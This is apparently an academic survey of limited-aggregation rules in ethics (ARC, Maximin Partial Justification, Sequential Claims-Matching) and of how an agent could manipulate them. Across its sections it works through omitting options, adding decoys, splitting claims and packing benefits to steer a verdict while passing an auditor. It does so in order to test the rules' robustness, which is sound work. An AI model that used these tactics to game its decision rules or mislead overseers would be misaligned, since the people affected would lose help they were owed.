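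David Lefkowitz tried to avoid this result by arguing that the chance to save a life gives the agent a reason to disregard harms that are irrelevant to death. The broken legs would then not count even before the tree fell, so the agent would have had to save the arms from the start. Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, replies that the chance to save the arms may equally give the agent a reason to consider the broken legs, which are relevant to the arms. Lefkowitz does not explain why the reason to disregard the legs should always outweigh the reason to consider them. Even if it does, it applies only while saving the life is an option, so his proposal would not stop an agent that leaves that option out.

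Kelleher thinks the result is less strange than Norcross supposes. Suppose Anne always beats Bill at Scrabble, Bill always beats Clara, and Clara always beats Anne. You have promised your uncle to place the wisest bet you can on a game among all three, and since no bet is wiser than the others, you draw Anne's name from a hat. The organisers then disqualify Bill. Because Clara always beats Anne, you must now bet on Clara, although you were never going to bet on Bill.

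This seems a good answer to Norcross, in whose example a tree falls by chance. It is less reassuring about an agent that controls its own menu. Bill is out of the game, so the new bet responds to a real change. An agent that merely leaves an option off the menu it considers has changed nothing in the world. It resembles a bettor who chooses Clara by ignoring Bill while Bill is still in the game.

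Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that ARC faces two problems because it requires a cyclic pattern of choice, and that Voorhoeve fails to solve them. Privitera discusses money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent has reason to accept one by one but that leave it where it started, only poorer. An agent that was going to do A might pay a little to switch to B, pay again to switch to C, and pay again to return to A. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that foresees the whole series could avoid the loss. Privitera adds that if morality requires people to do the right thing even at some sacrifice to themselves, ARC would sometimes require them to make sacrifices for no purpose.

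An agent that followed ARC and knew that all three options were available would choose B and keep it. It would have reason to trade A for B even with C available. But it would have reason to trade B for C only if A were unavailable, and C for A only if B were unavailable, so whoever runs the pump has to withhold first A and then B.

Privitera also questions whether ARC's rationale supports choosing B from the full menu. The rationale implies that someone with a headache should withdraw her claim so that the agent can help the dying person instead. But in a choice among A, B and C, withdrawing would lead the agent to prevent the injuries rather than the death, and injuries do not take priority over headaches in the way that a death does. So nobody can expect the people with headaches to withdraw, and the argument for B fails.

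Voorhoeve's best defence is that the agent owes the dying person respect, and can show it by refusing to put headaches ahead of her life, even if it doesn't save her. Voorhoeve compares this with a promise. You have a spare room. Taking in an asylum seeker would be generous but isn't your duty, and you would rather live alone. Then a former friend, whom you once promised a long stay, asks to come. It would be wrong to refuse him merely to protect your privacy, but you may refuse him to house the asylum seeker. So his request rules out living alone even if you never grant it, and if you aren't sure whether he asked, you should check whether he emailed.

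The comparison shows that an option can matter morally even if nobody chooses it. It does not fully answer Privitera, though, because the person who made the promise bears the burden of respecting it, while respecting the dying person burdens a million people with headaches, who promised nothing. The example also gives you a reason not to look for the email if you want to live alone, a temptation that Voorhoeve does not discuss.

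In a thesis on contractualism, Van Gils finds no satisfactory rebuttal to Privitera and concludes that ARC should apply only to choices between two groups. Harney and Khawaja are more hopeful and suggest that a method for combining competing claims across larger sets of options could meet the objection. Such a method would at least tell an agent what to do with A, B and C, though leaving out a losing option could still change the answer. Van Gils's restriction would suit a manipulative agent much better, because an agent facing three groups would get no verdict from ARC until it dropped one, and its choice of which to drop would determine whom it had to help.

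## Adding a losing option to change which claims count

An agent can also add a decoy, an option it does not intend to choose, to change the verdict on the other options. The decoy has to lose, because the agent would have to carry it out if the rule selected it. Under ARC, a losing option can still affect the result by making some people's claims irrelevant. An added option can sometimes also change how strong a claim is, but the strengths stay fixed in the examples below.

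### A life that makes headaches irrelevant

Mann's example in which one option prevents both injuries and headaches also shows how a decoy could work, although she does not discuss agents that add options on purpose. The strengths are still 100 for a death, 10 for an injury and 0.1 for a headache. Suppose the agent starts with only the two options that prevent injuries:

- P: save 1,000 people from serious injury.
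- Q: save 999 other people from serious injury and 1,000,000 people from headaches.

ARC requires Q, whose total is 109,990 against 10,000 for P. Now suppose the agent adds A, the option of saving one life. A loses to both P and Q by a wide margin, but under global relevance its presence makes the headaches irrelevant. Q's total then falls to 9,990, so ARC requires P.

Adding A doesn't make the dying person worse off, because the agent lets her die whether it chooses P or Q. It mainly harms the million people who keep their headaches so that the agent can prevent 1,000 injuries instead of 999. If P's group were customers of the company that runs the agent, the company would have a reason to want A on the menu.

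The decoy doesn't have to involve a life. If a claim counts only when it is at least a hundredth as strong as its strongest competitor, any claim stronger than 10 makes a headache irrelevant. One person whose slightly worse injury gives them a claim of 11 would be enough. The option of helping only that person would lose to P by 10,000 to 11, but adding it would still remove 100,000 from Q's total. An agent in a large hospital could probably find a real patient who fits, and in that case an auditor checking the menu for invented options would find none.

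Voorhoeve would defend the switch to P by saying that respect for the dying person requires it. Mann finds it just as plausible that respect only requires the agent to give the headaches no weight *against the dying person's claim*.

She thinks a more generous cut-off would not solve the problem. Under global relevance, a claim counts against every alternative or against none, so a cut-off that let the headaches count against P would also let them count against the life. Under binary relevance, Q wins whether or not the decoy, A, is available.

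### Whom an added option can harm

Under global relevance, adding an option can make a relevant claim irrelevant but never the reverse, because ARC compares each claim with the strongest claim competing with it. A new option may introduce a stronger competing claim but can't remove one, so the totals of the existing options either fall or stay the same. Withholding an option has the opposite effect, so leaving out A can make a million headaches count again.

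This protects the person with the most at stake. Suppose A beats another option when the agent has only those two. Adding options cannot raise the other option's total. Unless the agent finds someone whose claim is more than 100 times as strong as a claim against death, A's total stays at 100, so A can lose only to an added option.

For example, suppose an agent can choose between A, saving a dying person, and C, curing a million headaches. If the agent adds B, preventing 100 serious injuries, ARC requires B. Limited aggregation allows this, because 100 serious injuries can together outweigh one death. An agent that hoped to cure the headaches gains nothing by adding B, because it now has to prevent the injuries.

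### Permitting every option in a cycle

The dying person can lose this protection under other rules for choosing among three or more options. One is Brown's transitive closure maximization. Let *X* ≽ *Y* mean that *X* is at least as choiceworthy as *Y* when the agent compares only those two. The transitive closure of this relation extends it along chains. If *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* also counts as at least as choiceworthy as *Z*, even if *Z* beats *X* in a direct comparison. The agent may choose any option that is at least as choiceworthy as every other in this extended sense.

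When only A and C are available, A beats C and no chain leads from C back to A, so the agent must save the life. Adding B creates such a chain, because C beats B and B beats A. Each option then counts as at least as choiceworthy as the other two, so the agent may choose any of them. It may therefore cure the headaches and let the person die, even though it could still save her. The agent only has to make B available and never has to prevent any injuries.

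With these strengths, any number of injuries from 10 to 10,000 works. At exactly 10, B only ties with A, but the rule counts a tie as a link in the chain. No option then beats A, and the rule still permits the agent to cure the headaches.

A stricter cut-off only makes the agent add more options. If a claim had to be at least half as strong as its strongest competitor, the agent would need to add nine options instead of one, which is a modest obstacle if it can generate options easily.

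Mann reports that Brown regards the options in such a cycle as morally on a par, and also supports the rule with a principle he calls Expansion Consistency. It holds that if the agent may choose one option, and another is at least as choiceworthy in a direct comparison, the agent may choose the other too. The principle has some appeal, because an agent that chose B would struggle to explain why C was forbidden when C beats B. But it also implies that if any option in a cycle is permitted, all of them are. If the agent may choose A, it may choose B, and if it may choose B, it may choose C.

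Mann's objection, that curing the headaches still seems wrong, also counts against other rules. In a cycle of three, every option has one win and one loss, so no rule based only on which option beats which can match this judgement. A rule that forbids C but permits something else must therefore use more information, and it must also violate Expansion Consistency.

Someone who doesn't share her judgement about the headaches still has a reason to doubt the rule. Suppose the agent could also save 200 people from serious injury. That option beats A and loses to C, so it joins the cycle, and the rule permits the agent to save 100 people instead of 200 from the same kind of injury. These two options hardly seem on a par.

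### Maximin Partial Justification

Mann's own rule, Maximin Partial Justification, uses the idea that some defeats are worse than others. She imagines three boxers who have each won one fight and lost one. If one of them lost by a knockout and the other two lost on the judges' decision, the boxer who was knocked out seems to have the weakest case for the title. Her rule has five steps:

1. Compare the options in pairs, using ARC. If no other option beats a given option, choose it. If there are several unbeaten options, choose any of them.
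2. If every option loses to another, set aside those that are clearly out of contention. To do this, find the smallest group of options such that no option outside the group beats any option in it, and keep only that group. If there is more than one such group, keep them all.
3. For each remaining option, look at each option that beats it. Add up the strengths of the losing option's claims that are relevant to the winning option. This sum is the losing option's partial justification against that winner.
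4. If several options beat the same one, take the lowest of its sums, which represents its worst defeat.
5. Choose the option whose lowest sum is the greatest.

When A, B and C are all available, no option drops out at step 2. As before, A scores 100, B scores 1,000 and C scores 0, so the rule selects B.

Steps 2 and 4 matter on longer menus. Mann adds three options to the original menu of three: preventing 200 injuries, curing 2,000,000 headaches, and curing one person's headache. The last of these drops out at step 2 because it loses to every other option. The table shows the results for the remaining five.

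| Option | Beaten by | Lowest sum | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save one life (A) | 100 injuries; 200 injuries | 100 | 100 |
| Prevent 100 injuries (B) | 200 injuries; both headache options | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prevent 200 injuries | Both headache options | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cure 1,000,000 headaches (C) | One life; 2,000,000 headaches | 0 | 100,000 |
| Cure 2,000,000 headaches | One life | 0 | 0 |

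The rule selects the option of preventing 200 injuries. If step 4 took the highest sum instead, the rule would select C, because C has a great deal in its favour against an option that cures even more headaches, though it loses to that option. Mann rejects this version because nothing can be said for C against A, however well C does against other options.

The version that uses the highest sum would also be very easy to manipulate. An agent with only A, B and C could make C the required choice by adding an option that cures one more headache than C does. The new option would beat C and lose to A, and C's score would rise from 0 to 100,000. In the version that uses the lowest sum, an added option can reduce the score of an option that already loses but can never increase it.

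Mann argues that giving each option a single number and picking the highest does not bring back global relevance, because each number still comes from a comparison between two options, just as a boxer's worst defeat comes from a fight between two people. A claim can therefore count in one comparison and not in another, which global relevance does not allow. The scores do require the agent to measure and compare different people's well-being on a single scale, but ARC already requires this.

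It is harder to tell whether her verdict on A, B and C fits her argument about P and Q. There she held that once the agent has ruled out saving the life, it should count the headaches when it chooses between the remaining options. That reasoning might seem to favour C here, because B rules out A, and C beats B once the headaches count. Her rule excludes C because C loses to A, whereas Q beats A on its 999 injuries alone. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that the presence of A can determine whether the agent should choose B or C, even though the agent will not choose A.

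### What a decoy can do under Mann's rule

When A and C are the only options, Mann's rule requires the agent to save the life. Adding B makes B the required choice, but C is still forbidden. An agent that wants to cure headaches therefore can't make C permissible by adding B, as it could under Brown's rule.

The protection extends to menus of any length, provided the claim against death is relevant to every option. Mann does not state this result, but it follows from her steps. Suppose A beats some option X in a direct comparison.

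1. If the menu contains an unbeaten option, the rule selects an unbeaten option. X cannot be selected, because A beats it.
2. If every option loses to another and X is still in contention after step 2, then A is too, because no option that has dropped out can beat one that remains.
3. A satisfies one claim of strength 100, which counts against every option, so A's score is 100.
4. X's score is at most the sum of its claims that count against A. That sum is below 100, because A beats X.
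5. A therefore scores higher than X, and the rule does not select X.

So no matter how many options the agent adds, it may pass over the dying person only for an option that matches or outweighs her claim in a direct comparison. Mann (2026), summarizing her doctoral thesis, concludes that the Relevance View is robust to the criticism it has received. Her rule seems robust to decoys aimed at the person with the strongest claim.

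People with weaker claims are more exposed to this manipulation. Suppose the agent can choose only between B and C. C is unbeaten, so the rule requires the agent to cure the headaches. If the agent adds A, the three options form the cycle again, and the rule requires B. The agent thereby shifts its help from a million people to 100 by adding a rescue that it will not carry out. ARC with global relevance gives the same verdicts, so on this menu binary relevance offers no extra protection against the decoy.

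A much weaker decoy would again be enough. Suppose the agent adds the option of helping one injured person whose claim has strength 11. This option beats C by 11 to 0, because the headaches are slightly too weak to count against it, and loses to B by 1,000 to 11. The scores are 11 for the decoy, 1,000 for B and 0 for C, so the rule selects B and the agent does not help the added person. Without the decoy, C beats B by 99,000.

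The switch favours those with more at stake individually, which some people will welcome. But the agent could make it for any reason, and the rule would give the people with headaches no grounds for complaint. An agent rewarded for preventing serious injuries would always have a reason to look for someone with a claim just above 10.

### Why the margin of defeat is a poor guide

The rule could measure how badly an option loses by its margin of defeat, as is natural in sport. But in the cycle of A, B and C, C has both the narrowest defeat and the largest victory, so a rule based on either margin would require the agent to cure the headaches.

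A's margin over C cannot exceed the strength of A's single claim. The headaches don't count in that comparison, so the margin is 100 whether there are a million or a billion. The margins in the other two comparisons grow with the number of people involved. Mann considers C's defeat the worst because nothing counts in C's favour against A, but the margin does not reflect this.

A decoy would also be more effective than it is under Brown's rule if the agent had to choose the option with the narrowest margin of defeat. With only A and C available, the agent must save the life. If it adds B, the margin rule would require it to cure the headaches, whereas Brown's rule would merely permit that. Any number of injuries from 21 to 9,989 would have this effect.

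A designer might compare the totals by ratio instead. C's defeat by A, at 100 to nothing, would then be the worst of the three, and A's defeat by B, at 10 to 1, would be the mildest, so the agent would have to save the life. But the headaches would then act as a decoy. With only A and B on the menu, the agent must prevent the 100 injuries. If it adds C, it must save the life instead, even though the injured people's claims still outweigh that person's.

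## Adding an option that changes how strong a claim is

In the examples so far, each person could end up at only two levels of well-being, one with the agent's help and one without it. The strength of her claim depended on those two levels, so an added option could make the claim irrelevant but could not change its strength. An added option can change a claim's strength when the person could end up at three or more levels. Mann imagines someone who would be in perfect health under one option, have a headache under a second and die under a third. If the agent chooses the first, one could describe that choice as preventing a headache or as saving a life, and the strength of the claim would be very different depending on the description.

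Voorhoeve left such people out when he presented ARC. Mann considers this a gap worth filling, because the right answer in some of these cases seems to be the same as in the simple ones. Under global relevance, the agent can't compare claims across the whole menu until each claim has one definite strength, so the rule needs a baseline, the level of well-being from which the agent measures a person's claim. Mann tests three baselines and finds a counterexample to each. She does not discuss agents that add options on purpose, but each of her counterexamples contains a choice that ARC handles well, plus one or more options that make ARC handle it badly.

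On Mann's scale, death is 0, a headache is 99 and full health is 100. For simplicity, the strength of a claim here is the difference between two levels, although ARC also lets gains count for more when a person is worse off. A claim to avoid a headache has strength 1, rather than 0.1 as in earlier sections. Mann sets no exact cut-off for relevance. The calculations below assume that a claim counts only if it is at least a fifth as strong as its strongest competitor, so a claim to avoid a headache is irrelevant when someone else's life is at stake.

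### The worst possible level

Suppose the agent can save one dying person or cure a million headaches. ARC requires it to save the life. The agent then adds an option in which all these people die, and measures each person's claim from the worst level she could end up at.

| Option | Dying person's level | Level of each of the million | Total strength of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the life | 100 | 99 | 99,000,100 |
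| Cure the headaches | 0 | 100 | 100,000,000 |
| Let everyone die | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the million could now die, so curing her headache satisfies a claim of strength 100 instead of 1. This claim is as strong as the dying person's, so it is relevant under ARC. The rule now requires the agent to cure the headaches and let the person die, even though the consequences of the two original options haven't changed.

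In this example, the added option turns ARC into full aggregation. The million stay alive whether the agent saves the life or cures the headaches, so 99 points for each of them appear in both totals and cancel out. That leaves a million headaches against one life, and the headaches would win with any number of people above 100. An agent that used ARC's total as its reward would have a further reason to add the option, because doing so would raise its best score from 100 to 100,000,000.

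The decoy would also work if it left each of the million at 75 instead of killing them. Curing the headaches would then satisfy claims of strength 25 and win by 25,000,000 to 24,000,100.

Options like these are usually easy to find, because an agent that can treat a million people can usually harm them too. If the rule applies to everything the agent could do, the worst possible level for everyone will often be close to death, and ARC will behave like full aggregation without any manipulation. This seems a more serious problem than the decoy. With this baseline, ARC would provide the intended protection only when the agent had not noticed how much harm it could do.

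A defender of the baseline might accept the new verdict, arguing that far more is at stake for the million when they too could die. Mann replies that the case for saving the life seems just as strong as before. She adds that the agent could justify curing the headaches instead only by pointing out that the million are slightly better off without them. Supporters of limited aggregation reject that reason when there are only two options.

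### The next level down

A second baseline divides a person's claim into steps. The agent ranks, from lowest to highest, the levels she could end up at: *w*₁, *w*₂, and so on. An option that puts her at *w*₃ satisfies two claims, one to be at *w*₂ instead of *w*₁ and another to be at *w*₃ instead of *w*₂.

This deals with the option in which everyone dies. Each of the million people now has a claim of 99 to live with a headache and a separate claim of 1 to be rid of it. Both original options satisfy the claims of 99, and the claims of 1 are irrelevant, so saving the life wins, 99,000,100 to 99,000,000.

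An agent that wants to cure the headaches can instead split the dying person's claim. Suppose it starts with the same two options and adds 99 partial rescues, which would leave her at 99, 98, 97 and so on down to 1, while the million keep their headaches. Restoring her to full health now satisfies 100 claims of strength 1, while curing the headaches satisfies a million. Since the claims are equally strong, they all count, and ARC requires the agent to cure the headaches.

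With 99 partial rescues, this works however strict the cut-off is. With a cut-off of a fifth, 19 are enough, because they would divide her claim into 20 claims of strength 5, and a headache is just strong enough to count against each one.

Mann points out that giving extra weight to gains for people who are badly off would not protect her. It would make claims to the first steps up from death stronger than a headache claim, but one could make those steps smaller until the headaches counted again.

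An agent could also produce this result by accident. If it can vary the dose of a drug and lists each dose as a separate option, it will break the claim of the patient who needs the drug most into smaller claims. An agent that lists only "treat" and "do not treat" would save her.

### The best possible level

The third baseline is the best level a person could have reached. She suffers a harm if she ends up below it, and the size of the harm is the shortfall. Brown uses this baseline to state a version of limited aggregation in which the agent chooses the option with the smallest total of relevant harms. When each person has only two possible levels, this version gives the same verdicts as ARC.

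Neither of the earlier manipulations works against it. Adding an option in which everyone dies does not change the best level anyone could reach, and neither does adding partial rescues. A headache is still a harm of 1 and a death is still a harm of 100, so the agent has to save the life.

But an added option can raise someone's best possible level. In Mann's example, one person is extremely badly off, at 9.99999, and a million others are in full health. The agent could raise the one person to 10, but this would reduce each of the others to 90. If the only alternative is to leave everyone as they are, the rule forbids this, because a harm of 0.00001 is irrelevant to harms of 10. The agent then adds an option that would heal the one person completely but kill the million others.

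| Option | The one person's level | Level of each of the million | Harm to the one person | Harm to each of the million | Total relevant harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 9.99999 | 100 | 90.00001 | 0 | 90.00001 |
| Raise the one person to 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 (irrelevant) | 90 |
| Heal the one person | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100,000,000 |

The one person now suffers a harm of about 90 under both original options, which makes harms of 10 irrelevant. The choice between them then depends only on whether that harm is 90.00001 or 90, so the rule requires the agent to raise the person to 10. The million people together lose a trillion times as much as the one person gains.

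Mann takes it as clear that harms of 10 would be irrelevant here, but that depends on the cut-off. If a harm counted whenever it was at least a hundredth as large as its strongest competitor, harms of 10 would count and the manipulation would fail. The agent could still make a loss of 0.9 for each of the million irrelevant.

This decoy has to be bad enough to lose. An option that healed the one person and left the million at 75 would lose and still have the desired effect. But if the decoy left the million at 85, their harms of 15 would also be irrelevant, and the rule would require the agent to carry out the decoy.

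### Removing bad options first

A designer might try to remove decoys before the agent measures any claims. Mann considers a filter, suggested by a reviewer of her article, that removes every Pareto-dominated option. One option dominates another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Curing the headaches dominates the option in which everyone dies, because it is better for the million and no worse for the dying person. The filter removes the decoy, so ARC again requires the agent to save the life.

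Mann then adds one bystander, who has a headache under both original options and would be in full health if everyone else died. No other option now dominates the one in which everyone else dies, because it is the best one for the bystander. The bystander's claim of 1 is too weak to count, but it keeps that option on the menu. The claims of the million therefore stay at 100, and the headaches win.

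Mann does not apply the filter to the partial rescues, but it would stop that manipulation as she describes it. Restoring the dying person to full health is better for that person than any partial rescue and worse for nobody, so the filter removes all 99 partial rescues and leaves the dying person with a single claim of 100.

Adding one bystander whose headache disappears under every partial rescue is not enough either. The partial rescue that leaves the dying person at 99 would dominate the other 98, so only that one would remain. The dying person would then have a claim of 99 and a claim of 1, and the headaches would still be irrelevant to the claim of 99.

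The agent can get round the filter by adding options in which one claimant gains more as another gains less. Suppose two people are dying, and one course of a drug could restore either of them to full health. If the agent can only save the first, save the second or cure a million headaches, each dying person has a claim of strength 100 and the headaches are irrelevant. Now suppose the agent can also divide the drug, so that one patient gains 5 points for every 5 the other loses. Adding the 19 possible divisions splits each patient's claim into 20 claims of strength 5. No division dominates another, so the filter removes none of them. The headaches are now relevant, and their claims have a total strength of 1,000,000. Any division of the drug satisfies claims with a total strength of only 100, so ARC requires the agent to cure the headaches and let both patients die.

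An auditor would have little reason to object to any of the added options. Dividing the drug equally might even be the fairest thing to do.

The filter has no effect on the option that heals one person and kills a million, because no other option is as good for that one person.

Otsuka (2017), in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*, uses a stricter filter. He argues that an agent should set aside manifestly unreasonable options before deciding what to do. Otherwise the agent could tell a person with a serious complaint to count her blessings, because it might have enslaved and tortured her instead. This filter would remove the options that kill a million people, whether or not a bystander benefits.

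Excluding manifestly unreasonable options would not remove the options that divide the drug, and an agent could also design a decoy that is easier to defend than the first. Suppose a thousand other people will die under both original options, and the agent adds an option that saves all thousand but leaves the million at 75. Measured from each person's worst possible level, the totals are 25,000,000 for curing the headaches, 24,000,100 for saving the one life and 100,000 for the decoy. Curing the headaches again has the highest total. Yet anyone who accepts non-aggregation would choose the decoy over curing the headaches, so the decoy is hard to call manifestly unreasonable. Otsuka allows that an option can deserve consideration even if choosing it would be wrong.

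He also denies that a slight change in an option could make it reasonable to consider. He expects there to be options between those that clearly deserve consideration and those that clearly don't, for which there is no definite answer. This seems right as a description of moral judgement, but it leaves a specification incomplete, because an agent that settles the unclear cases for itself can admit whichever decoys suit it.

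### Comparing a person's outcome with every alternative

A rule could consider every level at which a person might have ended up, rather than a single baseline. Otsuka thinks that being worse off than one could have been gives a person a complaint, and that the complaint is weaker if another reasonable option would have been worse for her. He imagines a government choosing between two sites for an airport, one southwest and one southeast of a city. Villagers due south would suffer moderately from either. If the government picks the southwestern site, the villagers to the southeast suffer just as much as those to the south, but Otsuka thinks they have a weaker complaint because the airport might have been built next to them.

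His judgement is plausible when both sites are serious candidates. But it would also let an official weaken the southern villagers' complaint by listing a third site next to their homes. This would work even if the government never intended to build there, as long as the site was reasonable enough to pass the filter.

Harney and Khawaja reject the idea that a worse alternative weakens a claim. On their Combining View, a person's overall claim for or against an option is the sum of her gains and losses relative to every alternative. They also give each comparison less weight when there are many alternatives, so that an enormous menu does not produce enormous claims.

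Adding the same option can favour different people under the two approaches. In one example, Ann and Beth can each live to 70 or to 50, and the agent must decide which of them gets the longer life. Their claims are equally strong. A third option would let Ann live to 50 and Beth to 45. On Otsuka's approach, adding it favours Ann, because dying at 50 is no longer the worst that could happen to Beth. On the Combining View, it favours Beth, whose claim to the longer life is now 20 + 25 = 45, while Ann's is 20 + 20 = 40. Beth's claim would still be stronger if each comparison had less weight, because both totals would fall by the same proportion.

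Each original option dominates the third, so a filter could remove it. But the agent could again keep it on the menu by including benefits for other people. Harney and Khawaja suggest the same change to their examples, though only so that Otsuka would take every option seriously.

Mann doubts that any definition of a claim for the whole menu could avoid damaging counterexamples. She thinks that what an option does for someone depends on what it is compared with. Saving the dying person leaves a million headaches uncured compared with one alternative and saves a million lives compared with another, so no single number can represent both effects.

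### Measuring claims pair by pair

Her remedy is to measure claims separately for each pair of options. Each person has at most two levels in any pair, so the agent doesn't need to choose a baseline. The strength of a person's claim is the difference between those two levels, and other options cannot affect it.

This gives the right answer in all three of Mann's cases. Saving the life beats letting everyone die, and it beats curing the headaches because the million have only headaches at stake in that comparison. Restoring the dying person to full health beats every partial rescue, and it beats curing the headaches by 100 to nothing. Leaving the extremely badly off person at 9.99999 beats raising her to 10, because she has only 0.00001 at stake while each of the million has 10. It also beats the option that would kill the million.

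More generally, if one option beats all the others, the agent can change the verdict of Mann's rule only by adding an option that ties with or beats it. Most of the decoys aimed at the three baselines lose to the winning option, provided the agent estimates everyone's well-being correctly. The divisions of the drug, however, each tie with giving either patient the full course, because one patient gains exactly what the other loses. Each division also beats curing the headaches, by 100 to nothing, so the agent may divide the drug but may not let both patients die.

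Adding an option that beats the winner may create a cycle. Mann's rule, Maximin Partial Justification, then scores each option by its worst defeat. The previous section proved that the rule won't choose an option over saving a dying person if saving her would beat that option in a direct comparison, but the proof assumed that her claim has its full strength of 100 in every comparison. That assumption fails if an added option would partly rescue her.

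Suppose an agent can save a dying patient, who would rise from 0 to 100, or cure a second patient, who would rise from 40 to 100. Saving the dying patient wins by 100 to 60, and full aggregation and non-aggregation also favor it. The agent then adds a third option, a shared treatment that would raise the dying patient to 50 and ten people with a milder illness from 89 to 100. Mann does not consider such a case, but her rule gives the scores in the last column.

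| Option | Dying patient's level | Second patient's level | Level of each of the ten | Loses to | Score under Mann's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the dying patient | 100 | 40 | 89 | Shared treatment, by 110 to 50 | 50 |
| Cure the second patient | 0 | 100 | 89 | Saving the dying patient, by 100 to 60 | 60 |
| Shared treatment | 50 | 40 | 100 | Curing the second patient, by 60 to 50 | 50 |

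The shared treatment beats saving the dying patient because the ten people's claims of 11 are just strong enough to count against her claim of 50. They are slightly too weak to count against the second patient's claim of 60, so curing the second patient beats the shared treatment. Each option loses to one other, and Mann's rule requires the agent to cure the second patient. The dying patient dies so that one person with a weaker claim can be cured, because the agent added a treatment that it will not give to anyone.

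Her claim against the second patient is still 100. But the option of saving her is now scored against the shared treatment, where she has only 50 at stake. No filter would help, because the shared treatment is reasonable and nothing dominates it. A designer could instead measure her claim from her worst possible level, which would score the option of saving her at 100, but other added options could then shift that baseline and change the scores.

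## Packing different people's claims into one option

Comparing options in pairs settles how strong each person's claim is, but not which claims count when one option would help people whose claims differ in strength. An agent often decides which benefits go together in an option. Suppose it loads relief supplies onto two trucks but has fuel for only one, and then uses a rule about competing claims to decide which truck to send. If the verdict depends on how the supplies were loaded, the agent can control the verdict by choosing how to load them.

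Voorhoeve set most such mixed options aside when he presented ARC. Tomlin argues that the rule has to cover them, because even people with the same illness experience it differently and so have claims of different strengths.

### The anchoring problem

Tomlin identifies two readings of ARC's test of relevance. On Anchor by Competition, the agent measures each claim against the strongest claim on the other side. On Anchor by Strength, it measures every claim against the strongest claim overall. Tomlin calls the choice between them the anchoring problem.

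The two readings agree when the people each option helps have equally strong claims. Suppose one truck carries treatment for a dying person and some people with headaches, while the other carries treatment for serious injuries. The headaches count under Anchor by Competition, because they compete only with the injuries, but not under Anchor by Strength, because the dying person's claim is on the same truck.

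Tomlin gives a counterexample to each reading. Neither involves a scheming agent, but each shows how such an agent could change a verdict by packing different people's claims into one option. The calculations below again use strengths of 100 for a death, 10 for an injury and 0.1 for a headache, with a cut-off of a hundredth. A still saves one life, B prevents 100 injuries and C cures a million headaches.

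### Adding the same benefit to both sides

Under Anchor by Competition, B initially beats A by 1,000 to 100. The agent then adds a million headache cures to each option, for a different million people. The headaches on A's side compete with injuries, so they all count, and A's total rises to 100,100. Those on B's side compete with a death, so none of them count, and B's total stays at 1,000, which means ARC now requires A.

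The additions don't have to be equal. With 10,000 headache cures, A's total is 1,100, which is enough to win even if the agent adds a billion cures to B.

Tomlin objects that this violates a principle he calls Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, which requires the agent to give equally strong claims equal weight in deciding whom to help. Voorhoeve's appeal to respect doesn't answer this objection. The agent could respectfully pass over the dying person to prevent 100 injuries, so it is hard to see why doing so would be disrespectful when it helps the same 100 people and a billion others.

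### Making an option lose by improving it

Anchor by Strength blocks that exploit, because the headaches then count on neither side, but it allows another. C initially beats B by 100,000 to 1,000. If the agent adds a saved life to C, the headaches become irrelevant and C's total falls to 100, so B wins.

An agent that wanted to prevent the injuries could therefore look for a dying patient and load that patient's treatment onto the truck with the headache medicine. The truck would then stay behind. Keeping the original C available as a third option would not change this, since its headaches would be irrelevant too.

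Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew on its way to help the larger group. When the crew radios its ethics adviser that someone in that group is also dying, the adviser tells it to turn the boat around. This advice violates what Tomlin calls the Principle of Addition, that merely adding a claim to a group cannot make the group less worth choosing against a fixed alternative. Nor can the advice be a form of respect for the dying person, who would be saved if the headaches counted.

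Tomlin also tests two repairs. One treats every headache as irrelevant if any headache competes with a claim strong enough to make it irrelevant. This stops both exploits as described, but the agent can make the second work again by adding one headache cure to B when it adds the saved life to C.

Under the other repair, if a claim counts, every claim at least as strong counts too. Suppose the agent must choose between A and C and adds a single headache cure to A. The claim to that cure competes only with other headaches, so it counts, and therefore so do all the others. C then wins by 100,000 to 100.1. This seems worse than the original problem, because the agent now cures headaches instead of saving the dying person.

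Tomlin suspects that no anchoring rule can satisfy both principles. Mann replies that the internal logic of the Relevance View is sound. However, her rule for larger menus does not prevent these exploits, because they require only two options, and with two options her rule follows ARC.

### Matching claims one by one

Victor Tadros proposed dropping the single test of relevance. On his view, called local relevance, a headache can be irrelevant to a death but still count against an injury in the same choice. This goes further than Mann's binary relevance because it settles relevance for each pair of claims, not just each pair of options.

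Van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, turns this idea into a procedure, which he developed with Tomlin. Sequential Claims-Matching works roughly as follows:

1. Find the strongest claims on either side. If both sides have claims of that strength, set them aside one for one.
2. If one side has some left over, check whether the other side has relevant claims that together outweigh them. If it doesn't, choose the side with the strongest claims.
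3. If it does, set the strongest claims aside together with just enough of the weaker ones to balance them.
4. Repeat with the remaining claims until only one side has any left, and choose that side. If neither has any left, the agent may choose either.

The procedure stops both exploits. When the agent adds a million headache cures to both A and B, the life balances ten injuries, and the other 90 injuries balance 9,000 of A's headaches. That leaves 991,000 headaches on A's side and a million on B's, so B still wins. When the agent adds a saved life to C, the life again balances ten of B's injuries, and the headaches outweigh the other 90 by 100,000 to 900, so C still wins.

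Van Gils admits that the procedure is incomplete because it doesn't specify which kind of weaker claim to use when several could balance a stronger one. He gives a case in which that choice determines who gets help.

Balancing claims against each other can also leave fractions of claims. Suppose one person stands to lose 50 healthy years and three others stand to lose 20 each. Two and a half of the weaker claims balance the stronger one, so half a claim is left. Van Gils thinks another claim should have to be relevant only to that half, but notes that a sore throat could then outweigh a thousandth of a very serious claim. An agent that can adjust the contents of a package could make the remainder as small as it likes.

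### Horton's dilemma

Horton (2018) argues in *Always Aggregate* that every form of limited aggregation has an implausible implication when options mix claims of different strengths. His cases involve deaths, lost arms and lost fingers, but the same structure works with the claims used here.

In a choice between A and C, the life beats the headaches. If we add 200 prevented injuries to A and 100 to C, all for different people, A has gained more and should still win, but it loses under Sequential Claims-Matching. The life balances ten of C's injuries, and C's other 90 balance 90 of A's. The headaches then outweigh A's remaining 110 injuries by 100,000 to 1,100.

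On the first horn of the dilemma, the agent can let someone die to prevent headaches. If it had added 100 injuries to C alone, they would have outweighed the life by themselves, as limited aggregation allows. But here it added twice as many to the other side.

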